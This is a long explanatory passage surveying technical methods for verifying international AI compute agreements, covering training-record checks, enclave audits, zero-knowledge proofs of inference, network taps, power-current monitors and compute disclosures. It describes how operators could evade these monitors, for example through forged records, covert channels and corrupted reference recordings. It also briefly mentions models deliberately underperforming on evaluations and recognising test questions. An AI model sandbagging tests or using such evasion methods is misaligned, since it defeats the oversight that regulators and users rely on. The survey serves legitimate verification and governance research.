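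These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit. A copy made before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped training at that point. A verifier who wants to catch a run earlier can plan inspections around a lower threshold.

A harder problem is that the same chips also run scientific computing jobs, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell these from AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips. The scheme would then show only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the owner had opened to monitoring. It would not establish claim 2A, that known sites do no large-scale undeclared work.

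### Testing the training records

Shavit's whole scheme depends on the last step, because a false transcript that passed the tests would make a forbidden run look legal. A government could test a transcript by repeating the whole run, but doing this routinely would take as much compute as all the developers have combined.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues had proposed a cheaper method in 2021, called proof-of-learning, to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one and trains on the data the developer declared for that segment. The result should be close to the later checkpoint:

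‖W′ − W‖ < ε

Here W denotes the weights the developer declared, W′ the weights the verifier obtained, and ε an allowance for hardware noise, which prevents two runs from matching exactly. Repeating 10 of 1,000 segments takes about 1% of the original run's compute. The verifier then has about an 89% chance of finding at least one false segment if 200 are false, but only a 1% chance if one is.

Other researchers soon constructed false records that passed the original tests. A regulator also faces a more capable opponent than Jia and colleagues considered. Someone who falsely claims to own a model gains little if forging the record takes more compute than training the model. But a developer hiding a forbidden run can start from the true record, and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run.

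Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added two tests that are cheap enough to apply to every segment. One uses the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this for a piece of text d and weights W as:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Loss measures prediction error. If the model's average loss is 3.0 on unseen text and 2.9 on d, then M is 0.1. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the point where the developer claims to have trained on d. If the developer invented that checkpoint without doing the training, the jump will be missing.

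In the other test, the developer computes a fingerprint of the entire dataset together with a short random number, and uses it to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in the dataset would completely change the order. The developer therefore can't arrange the data to steer training towards a chosen result, and would find it extremely hard to construct a second dataset that fits the same weights.

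With 1% of the data sampled, the two tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the training run. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The memorization effect was clearer in larger models, up to a billion weights. The tests detected a training history that combined two different runs and another with made-up checkpoints.

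Extra, undeclared data was harder to find. The memorization test missed it because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. When the extra data made up 5% of one segment and came from a different source, the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment confirmed the discrepancy. Smaller additions can go undetected, including ones that plant a hidden behaviour in the model. The tests can therefore support a rule about the size or general content of a run, but they can't guarantee that the run used no undeclared data.

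The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model produces this data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. If a developer uses half of a run's compute for reinforcement learning, the method doesn't protect that half against a made-up data history.

### Progress since 2023

Baker and colleagues list further conditions that a genuine record should meet. For example, a model's performance should improve along the usual curve during training, and the verifier should be able to reproduce intermediate calculations as well as checkpoints. They also suggest making the developer account for all the work its chips do, so that it has no spare compute for constructing a false history.

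Baker and colleagues don't know which combination of conditions would be enough to verify a training run. One gap is that the developer supplies the training program, and a dishonest program could reproduce a false history every time the verifier ran it. Someone therefore has to establish that the code performs ordinary training, which Baker and colleagues count among the unsolved problems.

They also outline a system in which chips sign a certificate for every job and keep a count in secure storage. If the count is 41 and the operator presents 40 certificates, one is missing. This would support claim 2A as well as 1A, whereas Shavit's sampling does this only for chips without an exemption. However, the software that writes the certificates has to identify the model weights and training data in memory, even if the operator has disguised them.

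Several papers from 2026 aim to make repeated training more reliable. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system for companies that pay others to train models. The provider commits to its complete record before anyone selects the segments to check, and gets paid only if all of them pass. *Hawkeye* (2026) addresses the small numerical differences between chips that make exact repetition difficult. Neither removes the limits of sampling. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that replaying checkpoints takes little computation but gives only a statistical guarantee, while enclaves are fast but require trust in the hardware vendor. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems but require much more computation.

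*AViD Workshop 2026* still lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. It describes better prospects for proving which model is running, which seems feasible with current methods and has commercial uses.

### Safety tests in an enclave

Testing a model from outside creates a conflict over secrets. The evaluator wants to hide the questions, so that the developer can't train the model on them, and the developer wants to protect the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave to protect both:

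1. The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's signed report, then send in the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
2. The enclave runs the test in a restricted area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
3. The enclave publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that ties it to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions.
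4. When the model later serves users from an enclave, its fingerprint has to match the one in the log, and users can check this for themselves.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on an Amazon enclave that had no AI chip. They compared it with the same compressed model on an unprotected processor and with the uncompressed model on an AI chip:

| | Enclave | Same processor, unprotected | AI chip, unprotected |
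|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these prices, testing in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues' figure of 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the AI chip. Most of the extra cost comes from using a slow processor, since protection multiplied the cost by only 2.2. The test used a compressed model, and compression caused most of the loss in accuracy. An enclave can prove that it made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two are equally safe.

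Newer hardware removes much of the expense. In 2024, the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic tried a similar arrangement with GPT-2 and five test questions. Trask and colleagues have now tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. The questions, which no model had been exposed to before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, encrypted the questions and assessed the answers. By then the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

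Google and the evaluator also wanted to hide parts of their code, which makes it harder for the other side to check what the code does. Trask and colleagues address this by letting hidden code use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In the pilot, Google's model relied on some proprietary code that didn't fit the list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

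Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the checking. The pilot protected both sides' secrets better than a contract would, but AVERI still had to trust Google to act in good faith. By the strict definition, the pilot was an audit with strong technical safeguards. Trask and colleagues plan to address these gaps in later work.

### What an attested result doesn't prove

A valid report shows that a genuine chip ran a particular program on particular data, provided the chip's protections held. It doesn't show that the program is harmless. A matching fingerprint means that the code is the version on the approved list, so if the reviewers overlooked a flaw, the flawed program will still produce valid reports.

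Attestation can confirm that a test score is authentic, but even better attestation would not show that the test measures the danger. A model might do poorly on a biology exam and still be useful to someone planning an attack, or do well and be of little practical help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the science of testing AI is at an early stage, so many important properties may remain hard to verify even if the hardware problems are solved.

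A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately perform below their ability during evaluations. Attestation can show that users are served the same weights that passed, but those weights can respond differently to users' inputs than to test questions. Even if the questions are kept secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them, the model may still recognise them as test questions.

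### Trust in the chip supplier

The signed report replaces trust in the operator's word with trust in several other parties:

| Party | What the verifier relies on | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design has no hidden functions | Published designs and outside review |
| Factory | The chips match the design | Taking apart and scanning a random sample |
| Key-holder | Only genuine chips and sound firmware receive a signature | Withdrawing the designer's keys and giving control to the verifier |
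| Operator | Nobody has tampered with the machine | Sealed enclosures, cameras and inspections |
| Software reviewers | The approved programs do what they should | Public code that anyone can rebuild |

A national regulator can often trust the chip designer. An American designer that helped a customer deceive the US government would risk prosecution and the loss of its business. Enclaves also make deception harder, because the operator would usually need the designer's help.

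A rival state has less reason to accept a chip's attestation. If China wanted to verify an American company's training run on Nvidia chips, the evidence would depend on keys controlled by Nvidia, which the US government might be able to pressure. The United States would have the same objection to reports from Huawei's chips. The developer being verified may also distrust the chips. A Chinese developer using Nvidia chips might fear that a hidden function would reveal its weights to the US government.

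The protections have a mixed record even when the supplier is honest. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to test their products. Physical attacks have also defeated protections already in commercial use.

Shavit proposed tamper-evident packaging and random inspections. He also recommended open designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys, which several large companies had already agreed to adopt. Baker and colleagues would go further and have the verifier take apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, to compare them with the published design. This destroys the chips and requires their designers to disclose valuable secrets. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that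 replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several suppliers. Suppose two suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If the verifier requires matching results from both, a false result gets through only when both are compromised, which has a 1% chance. But the model and the questions are now in two enclaves, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 10% to 19%. Using several suppliers therefore suits tests where a reliable result matters more than secrecy, which is rarely the case when the test involves a leading developer's weights.

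Another approach is to do the checking outside the AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to produce records of training with a separate processor, placed beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Both sides could inspect this simpler device more thoroughly than a leading AI chip, and a flaw in it would be cheaper to fix. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster without any processor that both sides have to trust.

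## Checking that a data center runs only approved models

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training new frontier models but let data centers keep serving models that a joint body has approved. Training and inference use the same chips, so each country would suspect that some of the other's data centers were still training models while serving users. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a non-specialist's survey of the field, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools for checking this aren't ready. A pause today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. They could reopen once better tools were available.

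An operator that wants to reopen must show that its replies come from a model that passed its safety tests (claim 1A in Baker and colleagues' scheme) and that it isn't using spare capacity for anything else (claim 2A). Claim 1B, that the declared uses comply with the rule, becomes simple to check because a model is either on the approved list or not. Hidden data centers remain a separate problem.

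Genuine replies reveal little about spare capacity. A data center with 10,000 chips might need only 70% of them to answer its users. At the speeds assumed earlier, the other 3,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 96 days without affecting any replies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that a cheater can get around almost any restriction on AI research by using compute that nobody effectively monitors.

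### Repeating a sample of replies

A model's reply is the result of a calculation. Anyone who has the weights, the program, the prompt and the random numbers that the program used to choose between likely words can repeat it. Recomputation uses this to check a provider's records:

1. The provider commits to the approved weights and program by handing over their fingerprints.
2. It records every prompt and reply, and regularly gives the verifier fingerprints of these records.
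3. The verifier picks some records at random, and the provider loads them onto a trusted cluster together with the weights.
4. The trusted cluster runs the model again and compares the results with the recorded replies.

The order matters because a provider that knew the sample in advance could answer those requests honestly and cheat on the rest. Shavit's scheme for training runs has the same structure, but a reply is much easier to repeat than a segment of training because it takes only seconds and the weights don't change along the way.

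Sampling keeps the extra computation small. If the verifier repeats one reply in a thousand on machines that are ten times less efficient than the provider's, the extra computation is 1% of the original. In practice it can be less, because the trusted cluster already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

The trusted cluster also creates a security problem, because it holds the provider's weights and some users' conversations. Both sides could limit how much data leaves it. At a limit of 1,000 bits per second, a model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each would take about 250 years to leak. A 10-kilobyte description of a valuable new method would take 80 seconds, so a limit that protects the weights may not protect such methods.

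### Why two chips can disagree

Recomputation is not straightforward because the same calculation can give slightly different results. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 and 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

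A language model adds up billions of numbers for each word it generates. Different types of chip split these sums up differently, and even the same chip may do so when it handles more requests at once. The totals then differ very slightly. When two candidate words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which word the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

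An ordinary fingerprint doesn't work here because it changes completely when a single digit changes, so an honest provider would fail the test whenever the trusted cluster rounded differently. The provider could use somewhat slower software that always adds in the same order, but the trusted cluster would then need the same type of chip or a slower imitation of it.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. As the model generates text, the software records the largest values among its intermediate results and compresses them. The verifier processes the same text with the approved model and checks whether the resulting values are close enough to the recorded ones. The record is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a reply of 1,024 tokens.

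In the researchers' tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, the prompt or the precision of the numbers, and raised no false alarms. A provider can save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, but this lower precision may make the replies slightly worse. The method also worked across different types of chip and different orders of addition. Checking a reply took a fraction of the computation needed to generate it.

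These results suit the problem Ong and colleagues had in mind, where a provider substitutes something cheaper, but under a treaty the provider might be a state with years to study the test. Any allowance for rounding also leaves room for small deliberate changes. The fingerprint shows only that the approved model processed the text, so a verifier must also check that the model was likely to choose those words.

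### Zero-knowledge proofs of a reply

Recomputation requires running the secret weights on a machine that the verifier trusts. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can instead run the model on its own machines and prove that it did so correctly without revealing the weights.

A classic shortcut, Freivalds' check, shows how a verifier can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication takes about 10¹² steps. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether:

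A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only about 3 × 10⁸ steps, and if the numbers in r come from a large enough range, a false C almost never passes. The person making the claim must fix C before learning r, because otherwise they could construct a false C that passes.

Cryptographic proof systems build on similar random tests and also hide the secret numbers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It produces a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. FlashProve derives the random tests from the prover's commitments, so the prover can't change its answers after seeing the tests.

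The provider first commits to one exact set of weights. For each request, it can then produce a proof that those weights generated the reply. It does this after answering the user, so users don't have to wait. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give the main measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion weights:

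| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving, in batches of 24 requests | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Proving one request at a time | About 17 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17–21 seconds on an ordinary processor |

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. FlashProve saves a great deal of work by proving only the part of the model that is active. It also loads the weights a few layers at a time, so a single chip with 80 GB of memory is enough.

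Progress on proving which model produced an answer has been fast. Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) reported that proofs for models with billions of weights took hundreds of seconds per query, and proposed a statistical test that needs less computation because it samples parts of the calculation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it works in batches, or about a minute for a single request.

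### Proving every reply or one in a thousand

Proving a reply still takes much more computation than generating it. Anthropic compared FlashProve with a standard program running Maverick on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as normal inference on average, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The comparison isn't exact, because the proofs used a more compressed version of the weights.

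Using Anthropic's rounded range of 70 to 95, a provider with 1,000 busy chips would need another 70,000 to 95,000 to prove every reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would take only 70 to 95 more. If the verifier proves a share s of all replies, chosen at random, and m replies are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^m

| Share of replies proved | Extra chip time | Chance of catching 100 false replies | 1,000 false replies | 10,000 false replies |
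|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000–9,500% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 70–95% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7–9.5% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7–0.95% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

A provider that answers a million requests a day and substitutes another model for 1% of them sends 10,000 false replies. Requiring proofs for a random one in a thousand replies would almost certainly expose the substitution within a day, but would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a single false reply to an important user. A regulator who wants to rule out large-scale substitution can therefore rely on samples, and a user who cares about a particular answer can ask for a proof of that answer.

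The overhead is low only if the provider proves requests in batches. Proving them one at a time is about six times slower, and raises the overhead of checking one reply in a thousand to roughly 45–61%. Since the provider can produce proofs later, the verifier can collect a day's sample and request the proofs together. For a million requests, that would mean 1,000 proofs totalling about 19 GB, which an ordinary processor could check in less than six hours using a single thread.

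### Limits of FlashProve

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or a few pages of text. People now use models to read long documents and work for hours on programming tasks, which can involve hundreds of thousands of tokens. A proof for a short answer about a long document has to cover the document too, so proving such work could cost much more than the average.

Anthropic wrote its main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. One of the two programs for checking FlashProve's proofs is also written in Lean. It is slow but serves as a reference for the faster one, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

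The program that produces the proofs has no such formal guarantee. A mistake in it shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false reply, because the verifier doesn't rely on the prover's software. But a mistake could leak information about the weights, so the provider has more reason to worry about it than the regulator does.

Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". Even a finished version would prove only that certain weights produced certain replies. The provider could supply that proof for every reply it sent to users and still run a training job on the next rack of servers.

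### Linking the tested model to the served one

A safety test protects users only if they get the model that passed. Suppose an evaluator sends 5,000 questions to a developer and asks for a proof with each reply. All the proofs refer to the same fingerprint, and the evaluator publishes the test score with that fingerprint. When the developer later offers a model to the public, anyone can ask for a proof of a reply and check that it refers to the fingerprint with the passing score.

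The enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues tested make the same link using signed reports from a chip. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but both sides have to trust the chip supplier. With a zero-knowledge proof, they have to agree only on the mathematics and the checking program, which may be easier for rival states.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the link would also let users detect when a provider had modified a model and so invalidated its earlier test results. Even a small update gives the weights a new fingerprint, so the developer would have to submit the new version for testing. This prevents providers from secretly substituting models, but it also discourages useful fixes. A regime could offer a quick retest for minor updates, as long as someone checks that they are minor.

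A fingerprint of the weights covers only part of the product. The provider may add hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, or tools that let the model search the internet and run programs. Removing a filter could make the product dangerous without changing the weights. If the approval depends on these additions, the provider has to commit to them as well, and the proof or recomputation has to include them.

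Companies have their own reasons to develop this part of the system. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that it could reveal an attacker or a disloyal employee who had tampered with a server, and Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype. Constantin adds that customers of a routing service, which passes requests to several providers, could check that they got the model they paid for. There is much less commercial demand for proof that a data center did nothing else.

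### Recording what goes in and out

If a provider leaves a forbidden job out of its records, the verifier will never find it by sampling them. Network taps give the verifier another source of evidence. A tap is a device that copies everything passing through a cable. With taps on all of a rack's cables, the verifier has a complete record of the data that entered and left the rack.

The traffic can stay encrypted at first. The taps store it and give the verifier fingerprints of it. Inside the trusted cluster, the provider decrypts only the randomly selected parts. The cluster then has to reproduce the outgoing data from the incoming data and the approved model. Anything it can't reproduce needs an explanation. The proposal to fingerprint a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides trust describes one way to build such taps.

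The taps must cover every route out of the rack, and somebody has to inspect the wiring. Even then, a provider could hide information in replies that look normal, because rounding differences and random word choices give it some freedom to vary them. Researchers call this a covert channel.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that recomputation could reduce the capacity of covert channels to below 0.01%. A data center that sent users a trillion tokens could then smuggle out at most the equivalent of 100 million. This limit matters for reinforcement learning because generating the model's attempts at a task is inference, so a data center could produce them while appearing to follow the rules and send them to a hidden site for training.

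Taps can't show what happens inside a rack between messages. A group of chips could run a forbidden job for a week and send nothing until the end. Recomputation would catch the result when it was sent, if the sample included it, but the job would already be finished. To detect the job earlier, a verifier has to observe the chips while they are working.

### Measuring the electricity supply

The current a chip draws varies as it works, and training produces a different pattern from inference. A sensor outside the chip can record this pattern without access to the chip's software or the operator's data. Such sensors are called analog because they measure a physical quantity instead of reading digital records.

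*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable and senses the current inside it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while a chip was idle, training or running inference. He used the recordings of idle time and inference, the permitted work, to build a statistical model of normal behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the current doesn't fit that model.

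Kimpson's monitor needs no examples of forbidden work because it flags any unfamiliar activity. A system built to recognise particular kinds of training might miss a new kind. He also tested five ways an operator might disguise training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods, or windows, that contained training, including the disguised ones.

In a harder test, the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

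The monitor could raise an alarm within seconds, while recomputation and proofs may not expose a false record until the next day, and an inspector may not arrive for a month. An alarm within seconds would leave almost all of a 90-day training run to respond. The experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would work against a method of disguise that Kimpson didn't think of, and a state would have strong reasons to look for one.

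If each chip in a data center of 100,000 had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, the verifier would receive about 270,000 false alarms a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the real number could be several times higher or much lower. A large training run would occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips triggered them at once or repeatedly. But a harmless software update might also trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

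### The reference recording

The reference recording is the monitor's only source of information about what permitted work looks like. Kimpson tested two ways that recording could go wrong, and they had opposite effects.

He left idle time out of one recording, and the monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. An incomplete recording like this is a nuisance, but people notice it immediately and can make another. In the other case, the operator secretly trained a model while making the recording, so the monitor learned that training was normal. It could then miss hidden training later while raising no alarms on declared work.

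The reference recording must therefore also be verified. If the operator makes it alone and hands over the file, the system depends on the operator's honesty, however good the coil is. Even an auditor who watches the session may not be able to tell what the chips are doing, which is why the monitor is needed in the first place.

A verifier could control the session more closely by supplying the prompts, checking the approved weights and software beforehand, and disconnecting the chips from all other machines. It could then recompute a large share of the replies and compare the total number of tokens returned with the number the chips can produce at full speed. If the chips could have produced 10 million tokens in an hour but returned only 6 million, 40% of their capacity would be unexplained, and the verifier should reject the recording.

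Comparing recordings from different places would help too. The same model on the same type of chip should produce similar patterns in two data centers, so one corrupted recording would stand out unless a single operator had corrupted all of them in the same way. To guard against that, the verifier might want to make one recording on its own chips.

The recording also has to be repeated whenever a newly approved model or a faster program changes the current enough to set off alarms. Each new recording is another opportunity for corruption, and an operator could create more such opportunities by asking for frequent updates. A fixed schedule, with the verifier present each time, would reduce the risk.

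The current monitor is also less independent of recomputation than it looks. If someone defeats recomputation during the reference session, the error carries over to the monitor, and both checks may then fail together.

### Measuring full capacity

Accounting for the chips' time has a similar weakness, because the verifier needs to know how fast the approved model can run. An operator benefits from making its software appear slow.

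Suppose a chip officially produces 1,000 tokens a second, but the operator has a private program that produces 2,000 on the same chip. The operator can then serve all its users with half of its chips, while the records show every chip fully occupied. The verifier can reduce the gap between official and actual speed by using the fastest known program as its standard. It can't rule out a faster private one, although the current monitor may detect if half the chips are doing something else.

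Demand from users also rises and falls during the day, so even an honest data center will have idle chips. The simplest solution is to switch them off under seal, which removes them from the accounts. This works well for chips that nobody needs for months, but poorly for hourly changes in demand, because the provider wants those chips ready within seconds. The sensors are more useful in that case.

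### Limits that would make training impractical

A regime could also restrict the hardware so that a large training run would be nearly impossible, whatever program the operator ran. The verifier would then need to know much less about the workload.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange changes to the weights, while serving users mainly involves moving text. If a regime removed the fast connections between racks and limited each rack to 10 MB a second, a rack could still send more than 2 million tokens of text a second. But a full set of changes to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. A training run that needed 10,000 such exchanges would take more than 30 years.

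Some training methods exchange data less often and in compressed form. If compression reduced each exchange to a hundredth of its size, an exchange would take 17 minutes instead of 28 hours. How much these exchanges would slow training depends on how rarely the racks could exchange data while still training the model well, and researchers have little experience with such methods across thousands of racks. The limit would also hinder some legitimate services, such as those that handle video, which needs far more data than text.

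Regular memory wipes could strengthen the limit. The operator would erase everything on a rack and reload only the approved weights, so any progress on a forbidden run would be lost unless the rack had already sent it elsewhere. If the rack were wiped every five minutes and limited to the same 10 MB a second, it could send out 3 GB between wipes, or 0.3% of a one-terabyte set of weights. The difficulty is proving that the memory is empty. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours.

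Another set of limits applies to each task. Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 that an operator should have to divide all of a data center's traffic into separate pairs of an input x and an output y, which meet these conditions:

y = f(x), size of x ≤ A, size of y ≤ B, work ≤ C

Here f is the program together with its weights, which the operator fixed in advance by a commitment. A, B and C are the limits on the input, the output and the compute for one task. The verifier picks pairs (x, y) at random, and the operator has to reproduce y from x within the limits. The verifier needs to see only sizes, fingerprints and the amount of compute, so the operator can do this on its own machines and keep the contents secret.

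If A is 4 MB, an input can hold about a million tokens, enough for a very long document. A trillion tokens of training data would take about 4 terabytes, a million times the limit. The operator could try to divide the training run into a million small tasks, but each would have to start from the weights that the previous task changed. Those weights aren't part of the original commitment, and at one terabyte they are too large to count as an input, since they are 250,000 times the limit.

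These limits rule out a large training run more reliably than a small adjustment to an existing model. Some methods change a model's behaviour by adding a small set of extra weights, which might pass as an input. A rule against all further training would therefore need much tighter limits than a rule against training a new frontier model.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that training with current algorithms would probably be infeasible under either wipes every few minutes or recomputation that kept covert channels below 0.01%. It guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such limits, unless AI greatly sped up their research. Governments might need about a year to put the limits in place, so they would have roughly two years in total to prepare something better. AI already does a growing share of that research, so the time could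 be shorter.

### Whether to verify inference first

All these methods are easier to apply if a data center isn't allowed to train models. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, proposes developing verification for inference first and for training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that people who work on the problem are increasingly interested in this order.

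Inference is technically easier to verify than training because it uses fixed weights and a short list of approved programs, and each reply is small enough to repeat or prove by itself. FlashProve can already prove short replies from a 400-billion-weight model. Training changes the weights continually, and developers often change the training program too, which may contain their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues couldn't yet say which checks would be enough to verify a training run.

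Inference is also what most customers pay for. If governments can verify inference, a pause on training doesn't have to deprive people of the AI systems they already use. That makes the pause less disruptive and may make it easier to agree on.

Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful and doesn't want people to stop working on it, but she objects to staking all or most technical and political effort on it. She doesn't propose going straight to training verification either. She describes training verification as arguably more demanding, but says it would let some training continue.

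Relying on tools that can only confirm that no training takes place assumes that governments will agree to a complete pause in monitored data centers. Governments may prefer to limit the size of training runs, or to allow medical and scientific models. The tools would be of little help in enforcing such an agreement, so negotiators might have to choose between a stricter pause than they want and a limit they can't check.

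A complete pause could also become harder to maintain over time. Users will discover ways to make approved models do dangerous things, and fixing such a flaw often takes some training. If the regime forbids that training, people have to keep using a model with a known weakness or lose the service. If the regime makes an exception for safety fixes, it needs a way to verify that the training only fixed the flaw.

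This check depends on inference and training remaining distinct. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at tasks is a form of inference, and it can take up most of the compute. If it took 90% of a training run that needed 3,200 chips, and an approved data center could supply the attempts, a hidden site would need only 320 chips for the rest. Companies would also benefit from calling more kinds of learning "inference", such as when a model stores lessons from its past work and uses them later.

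Starting with inference is still reasonable despite these problems, because the tools for verifying it are closer to working and most of them would also be needed under a regime that allowed training. But the problems are a reason to fund work on verifying inference and training at the same time. Waiting for a finished inference system could leave governments with no alternative to offer if a complete pause proved unacceptable.

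### What a regime with some training would need

Keeping training and inference apart would make verification manageable. Most data centers could serve approved models under strict limits on data flow, while a few licensed sites kept the fast connections that training requires. Inspectors could then focus the most demanding checks on the licensed sites. If those sites held 5% of declared chips, the other 95% could use the simpler inference system.

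At a licensed site, the developer would commit in advance to the starting weights, the program, the data and the planned amount of compute. The verifier would rerun random segments of the training and use sensors and taps to look for unreported work. For reinforcement learning, the records would also have to include the model's attempts and their scores. Zero-knowledge proofs would protect the developer's secrets better, but existing systems can handle only inference or light fine-tuning, not the full training of a large model.

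The limit also has to apply to a model's total compute across runs. Suppose the rule allows 10²⁴ operations per run. A developer could carry out ten permitted runs, each starting from the weights that the last one produced, and end up with a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The verifier therefore needs records showing which weights each run started from and how much compute had already gone into them.

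After a training run, the new weights would need to stay at the licensed site until they passed the safety tests. Their fingerprint could then be added to the approved list. Before that, a copy running in any other data center would fail the inference checks as soon as the verifier sampled one of its replies.

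## Auditing company records of compute use

A data center that may only serve approved models has one permitted use, but a leading AI company uses its chips to train new models, run experiments, serve customers and test for dangers, often all in the same week. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, proposed that companies regularly publish how they divide their compute among these uses and let an outsider check the figures. The group calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes four steps: the company logs every workload, sorts them and adds up their chip-hours, publishes the split, and has a third-party auditor verify it.

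The aim is "pacing", which Lifland defines as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of ability. A company could publish how it divides its compute without slowing down, but competitors have little reason to trust its promise to slow down unless they can see how it uses its compute.

### From logs to a published split

Each entry in the log records who ran the workload, on what type of chip, when, and for how many chip-hours. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets used. For inference, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. It also keeps the text unless a customer's contract forbids it. In Dean and Larsen's sample log, one research job used 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to run a program called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9.

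Research entries must also link to any other jobs or AI agents that the recorded work started. An employee's short request to an AI agent might lead it to launch an experiment on thousands of chips, and without that link an auditor couldn't trace the experiment back to the request.

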